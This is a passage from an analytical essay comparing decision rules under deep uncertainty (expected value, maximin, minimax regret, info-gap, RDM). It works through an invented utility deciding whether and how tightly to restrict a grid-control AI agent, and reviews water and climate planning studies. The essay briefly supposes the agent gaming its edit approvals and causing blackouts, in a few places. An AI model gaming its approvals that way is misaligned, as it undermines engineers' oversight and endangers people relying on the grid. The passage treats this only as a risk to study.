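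Mogensen and Thorstad argue for robust satisficing partly because a policy that maximises expected value on the probabilities someone favours may be disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't rule out. They compare the credible probability distributions to members of a committee, and object that Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of maximin gives the most pessimistic member too much power. If two tax policies do equally well under extreme assumptions but one does much better under moderate ones, the moderate members' views should affect the choice.

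Saying that most distributions favour a policy, however, requires a way to measure what share of them do. If the measure treats some distributions as more likely to be correct than others, or all of them as equally likely, it is a probability. Savage pointed out that such probabilities over distributions reduce to ordinary ones. For example, someone who gives equal chances to two distributions, one with a 1 percent risk of a blackout and one with a 3 percent risk, is assigning a 2 percent risk, which is the kind of single number that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

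Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible solution. If the evidence doesn't support any single distribution, then no distribution in the set is the correct one, and a measure of the set's size isn't a probability. But they admit that this fits poorly with how RDM's developers write, since describing probabilities as "unknown" suggests that correct ones exist and we don't know them.

The reply also doesn't apply when analysts count futures instead of distributions, as they usually do in RDM, because exactly one future will happen. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who proposed an early measure of robustness in 1972, acknowledged that the measure was equivalent to treating all the possibilities as equally likely and valuing each at one if it was acceptable and zero if it wasn't.

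The share of futures in which a strategy fails can depend considerably on which futures the analysts run. Suppose a strategy fails whenever some failure rate is above 1 percent, and the analysts consider rates from 0.01 to 10 percent. The strategy fails in about 90 percent of futures if they space the rates evenly, and in a third if they space them evenly by factors of ten. Neither spacing is more neutral. Scenario discovery is less affected because the strategy fails above 1 percent with either spacing, and that boundary may be more useful to the utility than either count.

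### Why "good enough" instead of "best"

Robustness doesn't require a standard of "good enough". The domain criterion, proposed by the operations researcher Martin Starr in the 1960s, favours the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask why RDM should count the cases in which an option is satisfactory instead of those in which it is best.

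The economist Herbert Simon defended satisficing on the grounds that a person searching through options one at a time can save effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. Mogensen and Thorstad don't think this argument carries over to RDM, because its final comparison is between options already identified. The moral philosopher Michael Slote held that choosing something good enough can be permissible even when choosing something better would require no sacrifice. Applied to strategies, his view could permit choosing one that is worse than another in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid that result by treating robust satisficing as only a necessary condition, so that other considerations can decide between equally robust strategies.

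Their own defence comes from voting theory. Starr's rule resembles plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter picks every acceptable option. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of tax and subsidy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, so the mix wins under plurality voting. If the mix is then split into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30 percent, and the tax wins. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so a mix would still win.

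This matters for the utility because it could divide almost any restriction into variants. For example, engineers could review every edit before or after lunch, and the number of such variants shouldn't affect whether review is a good idea.

The defence works only if "good enough" means the same thing regardless of which other options are available. RDM analysts usually define success as low regret, so adding an option can change which of the existing ones count as good enough, just as it can change the choice under minimax regret. Lempert and colleagues favour regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit, especially for catastrophes. They argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, in which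 case regret would be zero.

A fixed limit treats all failures alike, regardless of severity. A strategy that narrowly misses the limit in 2 percent of futures scores worse than one that causes a regional blackout in 1 percent. Analysts can reduce this problem by using several limits or by examining the worst failures separately. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may not be the best system. Other voting methods don't rely on a standard of "good enough", and one of them might support a different decision rule.

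### What the analyst has to supply

Neither method requires a probability of catastrophe, but each depends on other choices that can affect the advice as much as a probability would.

| Method | Input | Example for the utility | What could change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info-gap | Best estimate | Blackouts per case of gaming, and growth of the backlog | Whose guess the analysis starts from |
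| Info-gap | Error measure | Factors of ten for blackouts, percentages for the backlog | How the two kinds of error compare |
| Info-gap | Requirement | Largest acceptable yearly loss | Whether it includes work the present staff can't finish |
| RDM | Futures | Ranges for gaming, missed edits and the backlog | The width of the ranges and the spacing of the values |
| RDM | Model | How edits and approvals lead to outages | Which routes to a blackout it includes |
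| RDM | Success measure | A fixed limit on losses or on regret | Whether the list of options affects who passes |

Info-gap also needs a model to calculate losses, but the model can be very simple. The utility could use a single rate for blackouts caused by gaming, whatever the route, and calculate how high that rate could go before each option failed. This would cover routes that nobody has thought of, but it wouldn't show the engineers where to add a check. An RDM model that follows edits through approval and testing could show them, but only for the routes someone had included.

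## One deployment decision calculated under every rule

All five methods can be compared on the same numbers in an invented example. Suppose the utility can deploy its grid agent without restrictions, deploy it with restrictions such as locked safety thresholds, allow it to make only the kinds of edit that engineers have made before, or not deploy it at all. The unrestricted agent provides 100 units of benefit, and a catastrophic blackout does 10,000 units of harm. The utility doesn't know p, the probability that the unrestricted agent causes a blackout. The example assumes that this probability falls to p/10 with the restrictions and to p/100 under the precedent-only rule.

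| Option | Benefit | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 100 | p | 100 − 10,000p |
| Restricted | 80 | p/10 | 80 − 1,000p |
| Precedent-only | 40 | p/100 | 40 − 100p |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is the baseline, which is what the current staff achieve without the agent. The utility keeps the benefit of a deployment even if a blackout occurs, so the unrestricted agent's worst outcome is −9,900.

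Restricting the agent gives up 20 units of benefit and removes 9,000p of expected loss, so it is better than leaving the agent unrestricted once p is above 20/9,000, or about 0.0022. By the same reasoning, precedent-only becomes better than restricted at about 0.044, and leaving the agent off becomes best at 0.4. If the utility knew p even roughly, it could choose using these thresholds alone.

### Expected value under three priors

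Each expected value in the table is linear in p, so a developer who maximizes expected value needs only the mean of p under the prior.

One common prior for a quantity of unknown size is log-uniform, which gives every tenfold range the same weight. Under this prior, p is as likely to be between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.0001 and 0.001. The average of a log-uniform prior with limits p₁ and p₂ is

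(p₂ − p₁)/ln(p₂/p₁).

With limits of 0.000001 and 0.01, the average is about 0.0011, so the utility deploys the agent without restrictions. If the utility raises both limits tenfold, the average rises to about 0.011 and it chooses the restricted agent. With a uniform prior from 0 to 0.1, the average is 0.05 and it chooses precedent-only.

The last two priors have the same upper limit and almost the same range. They lead to different choices only because the uniform prior puts 90 percent of its weight above 0.01, while the log-uniform prior puts 25 percent there.

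That quarter still accounts for about 90 percent of the log-uniform average. Under this prior, the restricted agent has an expected value of 69, compared with −9 for the unrestricted one, even though there is a 59 percent chance that p is below 0.0022, where the unrestricted agent would be best. The median of p is only 0.001, so an engineer who used it as a best guess instead of averaging over the prior would remove the restrictions.

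### Maximin over probabilities and over outcomes

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of maximin, the utility acts on the worst credible probability. If that is 0.01, the restricted agent is worth 70, precedent-only is worth 39, and the other two options are worth nothing, so the utility chooses the restricted agent. If it is 0.1, the restricted agent is worth −20 and precedent-only is worth 30, so the utility chooses precedent-only. If it is 0.5, even precedent-only has a negative value, so the utility leaves the agent off.

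A bound on p can rule out some options without any decision rule. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated option, meaning one for which some other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. If p can't exceed 0.01, the restricted agent is worth at least 70 and precedent-only never more than 40, so precedent-only is dominated. If p can't exceed 0.1, precedent-only is worth at least 30, so leaving the agent off is dominated. The utility has a reason to consider leaving the agent off only if its range for p extends beyond 0.4.

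Wald's original rule compares worst outcomes instead of worst probabilities. The worst outcomes are −9,900, −9,920, −9,960 and 0, so the utility leaves the agent off. If management insists on using the agent in some form, the same rule selects the unrestricted agent, because its worst outcome is 20 units better than the restricted agent's. All three forms of deployment can end in the same blackout, and it makes no difference under the rule that one of them is a hundred times less likely to cause it.

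The choice also reverses if the grid could suffer an equally bad blackout without the agent. Leaving the agent off then has a worst outcome of −10,000, the lowest of the four, and maximin again leads to unrestricted deployment. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, criticize worst-case rules for this. If one disaster is terrible under every option, a tiny difference in how bad it is can determine the choice, even when the options differ greatly in every other case.

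### Minimax regret and the list of options

Suppose p could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1 and the utility calculates regret from expected values. As p rises, the best available value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so each option's regret is largest at one end of the range. The utility only has to check the two ends.

| Option | Regret at p = 0 | Regret at p = 0.1 | Largest regret | Largest regret if "unrestricted" is deleted |
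|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0 | 930 | 930 | – |
| Restricted | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Precedent-only | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Not deployed | 100 | 30 | 100 | 80 |

The utility chooses the restricted agent because its largest regret, 50, is the smallest. If the utility removes the unrestricted agent, which it wasn't going to choose, it switches to precedent-only, whose largest regret is now 40 compared with 50 for the restricted agent. Precedent-only's regret when p is zero falls from 60 to 40 because it is no longer compared with the unrestricted agent.

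Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in some state can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable option that nobody will choose. In this example, the new option could be a much more powerful agent with a benefit of 1,050 and a loss of 20,500 in a catastrophe, which again has probability p. Its largest regret is 1,030. The largest regrets of the original options become 950, 970, 1,010 and 1,050, in the order of the table. The unrestricted agent has the smallest of these, so the utility deploys it, even though it loses 900 on average if p is 0.1.

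To reduce this kind of manipulation, Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one. The utility would then still choose the restricted agent after the powerful one was added to the list. However, deleting the unrestricted option would still change its choice from the restricted agent to the precedent-only one. They also prove that, within a wide class of regret-based rules, the only ones unaffected by unchosen options are equivalent to expected value under some set of probabilities.

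The choice can also depend on what counts as one decision. Suppose the utility has two sites, with the same payoffs and the same unknown p at each. If it considers them separately, it chooses the restricted agent at both, and the combined regret can reach 100. If it considers them together, it does better to use the restricted agent at one site and precedent-only at the other, which lowers the largest combined regret to 80. Anderson and Zachary found the same pattern in a problem with two identical projects. Under minimax regret, each project was worth doing when considered alone, but doing both was not the best choice.

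Minimax regret allows deployment at higher upper limits for p than maximin does. Once that limit is above about 0.11, the utility chooses precedent-only, and it never leaves the agent off, even if p could be 1. At p = 1, precedent-only has a 1 percent chance of causing a blackout and a regret of 60, which is less than the largest regret of not deploying, 100. But this result holds only if the utility treats each possible value of p as a state. If it treats the blackout as a state, every form of deployment has a regret of at least 9,900, so the utility leaves the agent off.

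Another rule averages the regrets instead of taking the largest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies both measures to climate policies and finds that they give similar results up to 2050. In the utility's example, the two measures favor different options. With all values of p from 0 to 0.1 weighted equally, precedent-only has the lowest average regret. Anderson and Zachary show that minimizing average regret is the same as minimizing expected cost, so this rule makes the same choice as expected cost under a uniform prior.

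### Info-gap with four requirements

Suppose the utility's best estimate of p is 0.001 and it requires a minimum expected value. An option is more robust the further p can rise before it misses that requirement. The table gives the highest acceptable p, and a dash means the option misses the requirement even at p = 0.001.

| Required expected value | Unrestricted | Restricted | Precedent-only | Not deployed |
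|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.0015 | – | – | – |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.03 | – | – |
| 30 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.1 | – |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.4 | any p |

Each of the four requirements selects a different option, in order. With only one unknown, the estimate doesn't affect the ranking of the options that meet the requirement at that estimate. It matters only if it is so high that some option already fails the requirement at that value. At an estimate of 0.002, for example, no option meets the requirement of 85.

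Setting a requirement therefore has the same effect as choosing a probability and maximizing expected value. With a requirement of 50, the restricted agent wins because it still meets the requirement at p = 0.03, where every other option falls below 50. The restricted agent therefore also has the highest expected value at p = 0.03. The same argument works for any positive requirement that some option can meet. A utility that estimates p at 0.001 but sets its requirement at 50 makes the same choice as one that believes p is 0.03 and maximizes expected value.

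### Testing the effect of the restrictions

The calculations so far assume that the restrictions cut the risk to a tenth. An analyst using RDM would treat that figure as uncertain too. If the restrictions only halve the risk, the restricted agent's expected value is 80 − 5,000p. This falls below the expected value of precedent-only at p = 0.0082 instead of 0.044, and the restricted agent is the best option only between 0.004 and 0.0082. If the restrictions leave more than 67 percent of the risk in place, the restricted agent is not the best option at any p.

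A similar uncertainty affects estimates of how much society should spend on AI safety. Charles Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. If that risk were spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, but only if the spending were effective enough.

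A small version of the RDM procedure could use 12 futures, combining four values of p (0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) with restrictions that leave 10, 50 or 90 percent of the risk. If success means an expected value of at least 50, the restricted agent succeeds in seven futures, the unrestricted agent in six, and the other two options in none. If success means at least 25, precedent-only succeeds in all 12 and the restricted agent in eight. Precedent-only has an advantage here because it is assumed to leave a hundredth of the risk in every future, while the effect of the other restrictions varies. If it left a tenth, it would succeed in nine futures.

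The restricted agent falls below 25 when the product of p and the remaining share of the risk exceeds 0.0055. The utility therefore has a reason to look for an option that depends less on that unknown share.

For example, the utility could spend 5 units testing the restrictions before deciding. Suppose that p is 0.02 and the restrictions leave either 10 or 50 percent of the risk. The restricted agent is worth 60 in the first case and −20 in the second, while the precedent-only option is worth 38 in both. If the utility runs the test and picks the better option, it gets 55 or 33, which is 5 units below the best result in each case. Without the test, it could fall short by 22 units if it chooses the precedent-only option, or by 58 if it chooses the restricted agent.

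The calculation assumes that the test measures how much of the catastrophic risk remains. A real test would more likely measure ordinary gaming, as Thaman's did. Gaming fell eightfold there, close to the example's factor of ten, but nobody measured whether the remaining gaming was more or less dangerous.

### The framings side by side

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) divides calculations like these into three steps. The analyst converts each option's results into raw values, regrets, or passes and failures, then selects which futures count, and finally combines the results into a single number. The analyst's choice at each step can change the answer. For instance, raising the upper limit for p changes which futures count, while deleting an option changes the conversion into regret.

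| Rule | Framing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Log-uniform prior, 0.000001 to 0.01 | Unrestricted |
| Expected value | Log-uniform prior, 0.00001 to 0.1 | Restricted |
| Expected value | Uniform prior, 0 to 0.1 | Precedent-only |
| Maximin | Worst probability 0.01 | Restricted |
| Maximin | Worst probability 0.1 | Precedent-only |
| Maximin | Worst probability 0.5 | Not deployed |
| Maximin | Worst outcome | Not deployed |
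| Maximin | Worst outcome, with some deployment required | Unrestricted |
| Minimax regret | p from 0 to 0.1, four options | Restricted |
| Minimax regret | The same, without the unrestricted option | Precedent-only |
| Minimax regret | The same, with all four options and a more powerful agent | Unrestricted |
| Info-gap | At least 85 | Unrestricted |
| Info-gap | At least 50 | Restricted |
| Info-gap | At least 30 | Precedent-only |
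| Info-gap | At least 0 | Not deployed |
| RDM, counting successes | At least 50 | Restricted |
| RDM, counting successes | At least 25 | Precedent-only |

How often an option appears has no significance, because the framings are there to show how the choice can change. But some framings are more reasonable than others. A utility that wants the agent to clear a backlog can defend a requirement of 50 by pointing to the backlog, and it can check whether the more powerful agent is for sale. Defending an upper limit of 0.01 rather than 0.1 would be much harder.

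### Conservatism as a continuous setting

Real restrictions come in more than four strengths. Let c be the degree of conservatism, starting from zero for an unrestricted agent. Suppose each unit of c costs k in lost usefulness, and the probability of catastrophe falls exponentially as c rises. If L is the loss in a catastrophe, the total expected cost is

kc + pL·exp(−ac),

where a is the rate at which restriction reduces the risk. Tightening the restrictions is worthwhile as long as the next small step saves more expected loss than it costs. The best setting is where the two are equal:

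k = apL·exp(−ac), which gives c = ln(apL/k)/a.

If apL is smaller than k, even the first step costs more than it saves, and the best setting is zero.

*Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) derived a formula of this kind for Dutch dikes. A flood in February 1953 had killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, and a government commission needed to know how high to rebuild the dikes. In the paper's model, c is the extra height of the dike, k is the cost per metre, and the yearly chance of a flood falls exponentially with height.

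The utility uses a = ln 10, so that each unit of c cuts the risk to a tenth, and k = 30, the average benefit lost per step from the unrestricted agent to precedent-only. With L = 10,000, the best setting of c is zero if p is below about 0.0013, about 0.89 at p = 0.01, and about 1.89 at p = 0.1. Above the cutoff, every tenfold increase in p adds one unit of restriction and 30 units of lost benefit, while the remaining expected loss from catastrophe stays at k/a, or about 13 units.

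These formulas also give the waste from a wrong estimate. If the utility overestimates p tenfold, it restricts the system by ln(10)/a too much. This gives up 2.3k/a but lowers the remaining expected loss from k/a to 0.1k/a, for a net waste of about 1.4k/a. If it underestimates p tenfold, it saves 2.3k/a in restriction but raises the expected loss from k/a to 10k/a, for a net waste of about 6.7k/a. With the utility's numbers, the overestimate wastes 18 units and the underestimate wastes 87.

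In general, if the estimate is m times the true probability and both settings are above zero, the waste is

(k/a)(ln m + 1/m − 1).

Apart from the factor k/a, this is the formula Wu and Hilton used to score estimates of rare outputs, so a developer whose costs follow this model could use their score directly to choose between estimators. The imbalance grows with the size of the error. A hundredfold underestimate wastes about 94k/a, compared with 3.6k/a for a hundredfold overestimate.

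### When only a range is known

Suppose the utility knows only that p is between p₁ and p₂, and that the best setting is above zero at both ends. At any setting, the expected cost is highest when p is highest, so a utility that uses maximin over probabilities acts as if p = p₂.

Minimax regret takes a little more work. The lowest achievable cost at a given p is (k/a)(1 + ln(apL/k)). The regret of a setting c is its cost minus this amount. As a function of p, it is a straight line minus a logarithm, which curves upward, so the largest regret is again at one end of the range. Tightening the restrictions from the best setting for p₁ towards the best setting for p₂ increases the regret at p₁ and reduces it at p₂. The largest regret is therefore smallest where the two are equal:

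p₁L·exp(−ac) − (k/a) ln p₁ = p₂L·exp(−ac) − (k/a) ln p₂.

The terms that don't depend on p have cancelled. Solving for the remaining expected loss gives

L·exp(−ac) = (k/a) ln(p₂/p₁)/(p₂ − p₁),

which is the condition for the best setting when

p = (p₂ − p₁)/ln(p₂/p₁).

This is the average of the log-uniform prior. In this model, a utility that minimizes its largest regret without assigning probabilities chooses the same setting as one that maximizes expected value under a log-uniform prior over the same range.

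For a range from 0.01 to 0.1, both act as if p were 0.039 and set c at about 1.48, while maximin gives 1.89. The largest regret is about 8 units under minimax regret and 18 under maximin. The effective probability still depends on both limits, but more on the upper one. Doubling p₂ raises it from 0.039 to 0.063, while halving p₁ lowers it only to 0.032.

The formula requires both best settings to be above zero. As p₁ approaches zero, the formula's average also approaches zero, which would mean no restriction at all. But for a range from 0 to 0.1, the correct setting is about 1.16, as if p were 0.019. This is because the utility can't set the restrictions below zero however small p is, so the regret at the lower end stops growing.

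Minimax choices don't always correspond to a probability in this way. Anderson and Zachary describe a result by Shapiro and Kleywegt that guarantees such probabilities exist when the settings are continuous and the cost curves bend upward. Anderson and Zachary also give an example with three separate options in which no probabilities would lead to the minimax choice.

They also prove that a single continuous setting depends on at most two scenarios, provided that each scenario's cost has no more than one dip and the solution is unique. Their main example is Britain's electricity system. Each year its operator recommends how much generating capacity to secure, using a cost that rises steadily with capacity plus an expected shortage that falls roughly exponentially. This is the utility's cost function in another form. The 2015 report considered five core scenarios and 14 variations for the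 winter of 2019–20 and used minimax regret to recommend 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme variations alone had determined the result. The other 17 scenarios could have changed without affecting it, as long as they didn't become more extreme than those two. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

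In a worst-case calculation with several unknowns, the analyst also has to decide whether all of them could be bad at once. Van Dantzig assumed the most unfavourable values he considered realistic for his uncertain constants, including the fastest sinking of the land and the highest value of the property behind the dike, and got a dike height of 6.73 metres. He called this combination rather pessimistic and thought about 6 metres was reasonable, because several more plausible combinations gave roughly that height. The utility would have to make the same judgement if it were unsure of k, L and a as well as p.

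### What the continuous model assumes

All these results depend on the assumption that restriction reduces risk smoothly and at a known rate. Van Dantzig had some evidence for his version of this assumption, because high tides at the Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 closely fitted an exponential curve. But the highest floods tended to lie above the curve, possibly because a different type of storm caused them, and he accepted that there were no grounds for expecting the curve to hold in the long run. The utility has no comparable record of how much rarer blackouts become as it tightens its restrictions.

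If each unit of restriction cuts the risk by a factor of about 3.2 instead of ten, the setting that seemed best for p = 0.1 leaves an expected loss of 114 units instead of 13, so the utility would have chosen a poor setting even though its estimate of p was correct.

The risk may also fall in jumps. Suppose the restrictions don't reduce the risk until c reaches 1, where they close the only loophole that matters. At p = 0.01 the formula gives a setting of 0.89, which loses 27 units of usefulness and leaves the whole expected loss of 100. A setting of 1 would have brought the total loss to 30 units. Near such a jump, a small mistake in c can matter more than a large one in p. *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018) identifies another kind of jump as a limitation of models like van Dantzig's, which assume no damage until water breaches or overtops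 the dike and total damage after that.

Restricting the agent may not reduce the risk from some routes to catastrophe. For example, the agent might cause a blackout through an edit that looks like the ones engineers have always approved. If such routes account for 5 percent of the risk and p is 0.1, they add 50 units of expected loss at every setting. The best setting hardly changes, but the total cost rises from 70 to 119. That is more than the agent's benefit of 100, so the utility should leave the agent off, even though the formula for c still gives a moderate degree of restriction.

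## Planning studies that compared the methods on one problem

Water and climate planners also have to decide how cautious to be without knowing the probability of the worst outcome, and some have run several decision methods on the same model. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) describes the case most like the utility's. A town wants to grow, which means letting more phosphorus run into its lake. Above some concentration the lake turns cloudy, possibly permanently, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

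### A lake with a hidden threshold

Lempert and Collins compared expected value, the precautionary principle and three approaches to robust decisions. The first robust approach accepts somewhat worse performance if the best estimate is right, in exchange for depending less on that estimate. The second looks for strategies that do well enough over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three robust approaches identified similar strategies as the most robust.

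ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from a university course, rebuilds the model. If X is this year's phosphorus concentration and L is the town's pollution, next year's concentration is

0.2X + b + L,

where b is the natural inflow, which averages 0.1 and varies from year to year. Once X reaches the threshold, the lake begins to recycle its own phosphorus, which adds another 0.25 a year. The town gains 1 unit of value per unit of pollution and loses 10 units in every year that the lake is cloudy. Cutting pollution back has a smaller cost.

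The town chooses how much pollution to allow at first, how much more to allow each year, and how large a safety margin to keep below its estimate of the threshold. It concludes from nearby lakes that the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9 and most likely near 0.8. Strategy A, which has the highest expected value given that evidence, starts at 0.31 and rises by up to 0.027 a year. Strategy G starts at 0.01, rises by up to 0.01 a year and keeps a safety margin about twice as large. The table gives each strategy's average value over 100 years, with later years discounted.

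| Strategy | Threshold at 0.9 | Threshold at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15.2 | −310.8 |
| G | 7.3 | −17.4 |

Strategy A loses so much at the lower threshold because its first step is too large. The lake starts at 0.125, so after one year the concentration is about 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435. That is above the threshold of 0.3, and the town has crossed it before any measurement could change its policy. Stopping all pollution would not clear the lake, because a cloudy lake with no pollution settles at (0.1 + 0.25)/(1 − 0.2), or about 0.44, which is also above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.6, the lake would clear after the town stopped polluting.

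This loss barely affects Strategy A's expected value, because the town's evidence implies less than one chance in a thousand that the threshold is below 0.35. But the evidence comes from other lakes, and the town may doubt that its own lake resembles them. Wrongly choosing G would lose 8 units, while wrongly choosing A would lose 293. If the threshold is either 0.9 or 0.3, A has the higher expected value only when the probability of 0.9 is above about 97 percent. A town that maximized expected value but allowed a 3 percent chance that its evidence was badly wrong would therefore also choose G. The choice depends much more on the probability the town gives to the low threshold than on whether it uses expected value or a robust method.

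Counting the futures in which each option is acceptable also favours G. Lempert and Collins treat a regret of up to 12 as acceptable. In the ENGS 199.20 exercise, G stays within that limit at every threshold tested, while A exceeds it when the threshold is below 0.6.

These figures are illustrative because the exercise's author could not fully reproduce the original results, read Strategy G's settings off a graph, and calculated regret from these two strategies alone. With more strategies, the town might find one that starts as low as G and then expands faster. Lempert and Collins conclude that robust strategies may be better than optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough.

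Other researchers had already found that expected value could do badly on this problem. *The Lake Problem*, a short guide to the literature, describes a 2003 study by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock in which people who maximized expected utility could make the lake collapse repeatedly because they were uncertain about its threshold.

### When the rules agree

The most detailed comparison of robustness measures comes from McPhail and colleagues, who tested 10 of them on three planning problems:

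- In Adelaide, the planners had 72 ways to expand the water supply, with options such as desalination plants and rainwater tanks. The researchers measured how often each plan met demand under 125 scenarios.
- At Lake Como in Italy, the operators had 19 policies for releasing water. Storing snowmelt helps farmers in summer but raises the risk of floods. The researchers used 28 climate scenarios.
- On the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta, there were 11 long-term plans for flood protection. The researchers tested them in 3,000 futures that varied the climate, land use and strength of the dikes.

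McPhail and colleagues checked whether two measures ranked each pair of options in the same order. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the two measures agreed. "Equal weights" is Laplace's rule, and "best case" ranks each option by its best result. "Own median" adds up how far an option falls below its own median result in the worse half of the futures.

| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como floods | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas casualties |
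|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Maximin and equal weights | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and best case | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Minimax regret and own median | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |

Equal weights and minimax regret agreed on at least 89 percent of pairs in every problem, and outside Adelaide maximin mostly agreed with both. This is encouraging for a developer who can't decide between the rules, but the Waas results suggest that the agreement came from the particular plans being compared. For flood damage, even rankings by worst case and by best case agreed on 95 percent of pairs, so the plans must have kept nearly the same order in good futures and bad ones. When one option beats another in every future, all these rules will usually prefer it.

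The ranking of the utility's options changes with the probability of catastrophe. In the invented example, the unrestricted agent was the best option when that probability was low and the worst when it was high. McPhail and colleagues also left cost out of the Waas comparison because it rarely varied between futures. For the utility, a comparison that ignored the cost of restrictions would favour the tightest ones.

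Two rules can rank most pairs of plans the same way and still choose different plans. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so two rules that agree on 95 percent of them still disagree on about 128, and the best two plans could be one of those pairs.

### Why the rules disagreed

In Adelaide, maximin agreed with the other two rules on fewer than half the pairs. Many of the plans never met demand in the worst scenario, so their reliability there was zero. Maximin uses only that scenario, so it ranked these plans as equal even when they differed greatly in the others. Much of the disagreement therefore came from ties under maximin, not necessarily from opposite rankings. The utility had almost the same problem when every form of deployment could end in the same blackout.

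At Lake Como, the own-median measure and minimax regret disagreed because they use different baselines. The own-median measure compares a policy with its own typical result, while minimax regret compares it with the best policy in each future. For floods, the two measures ranked 97 percent of policy pairs the same way. For irrigation, they did so for only 6 percent, so one ranking was almost the reverse of the other, although the policies and climate scenarios were the same. McPhail and colleagues explain that warming changes the timing of the snowmelt and reduces summer water by different amounts in different scenarios. The policies save water in different ways, so their results have uneven spreads, which the own-median measure captures and minimax regret does not.

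A measure based on an option's own median rewards consistency, even if the results are consistently poor. If the utility used this measure, leaving the agent off would score perfectly because the result would be the same in every future. A developer who asks for "robust" performance should therefore say whether that means predictable results or good ones.

The definition of success can also change the decision. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, set out a taxonomy of methods that includes RDM and info-gap. According to McPhail and colleagues, Herman's team compared two measures based on regret with two based on meeting a requirement, and found that the choice of measure could significantly change which plan to adopt. The two regret measures tended to give similar results. McPhail and colleagues also describe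 a 2016 study of Lake Como, in which Giuliani and Castelletti compared maximin, minimax regret, equal weights, Hurwicz's rule and best case. Giuliani and Castelletti concluded that planners who use a rule that doesn't match their preferences can underestimate how well the system will perform.

There is less evidence about info-gap. McPhail and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because it focuses on a single estimate, which Sniedovich criticized, and partly because it assumes that every uncertainty grows at the same rate. They cite a 2016 study by Roach and colleagues in which choosing between info-gap and a count of acceptable futures could greatly change the trade-offs that planners faced. Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap and RDM to greenhouse gas emission paths with an uncertain climate threshold in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012). They note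 that the methods have much in common, since both represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures and look for strategies that are insensitive to it.

### When the range of futures decides the answer

Some of the largest disagreements had little to do with the decision rule. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a dispute over terrorism insurance in the United States. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, so Congress guaranteed part of their losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and one question was whether renewal would save taxpayers money.

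The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied this payment from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses, along with 16 other assumptions, and ran thousands of combinations. The guarantee saved money over a very wide range of them. The two most important uncertainties were the size of the payment and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses.

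A conventional forecast would also have favoured renewal if it had assumed almost any payment above zero. The conclusions were opposite because the forecast fixed the payment at an extreme value, zero. The utility would make the same mistake if it compared decision rules carefully but assumed that engineers catch every bad edit.

In a second case, a Californian water agency had written a long-term plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 scenarios and it failed in about 120, meaning it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The high costs came from a combination of less rain, less of it reaching the groundwater, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. None of these alone made the plan fail.

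RAND then added a review every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand became too large. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also recycled more water and stored more of the surplus from wet years, which failed in 25 cases. These numbers depend on which cases RAND ran and on the 20 percent limit, and the account comes from the organization that developed the method. But the drop from 120 failures to about 30 came from adding a better option, which neither maximin nor minimax regret could have done, because both only choose among the options listed.

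### What carries over to an AI deployment

The utility could use even a rough model to check whether the ranking of its options changes from one future to another. If it doesn't, the utility has little reason to argue about which rule to use. If it does, the utility can calculate several measures, as Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt recommend in *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016), and look at an option's average result separately from the spread around it. McPhail and colleagues suggest considering more extreme futures when failure would be severe, and using regret when planners worry about paying for protection they turn out not to need. The utility has both concerns, so this advice doesn't settle its choice.

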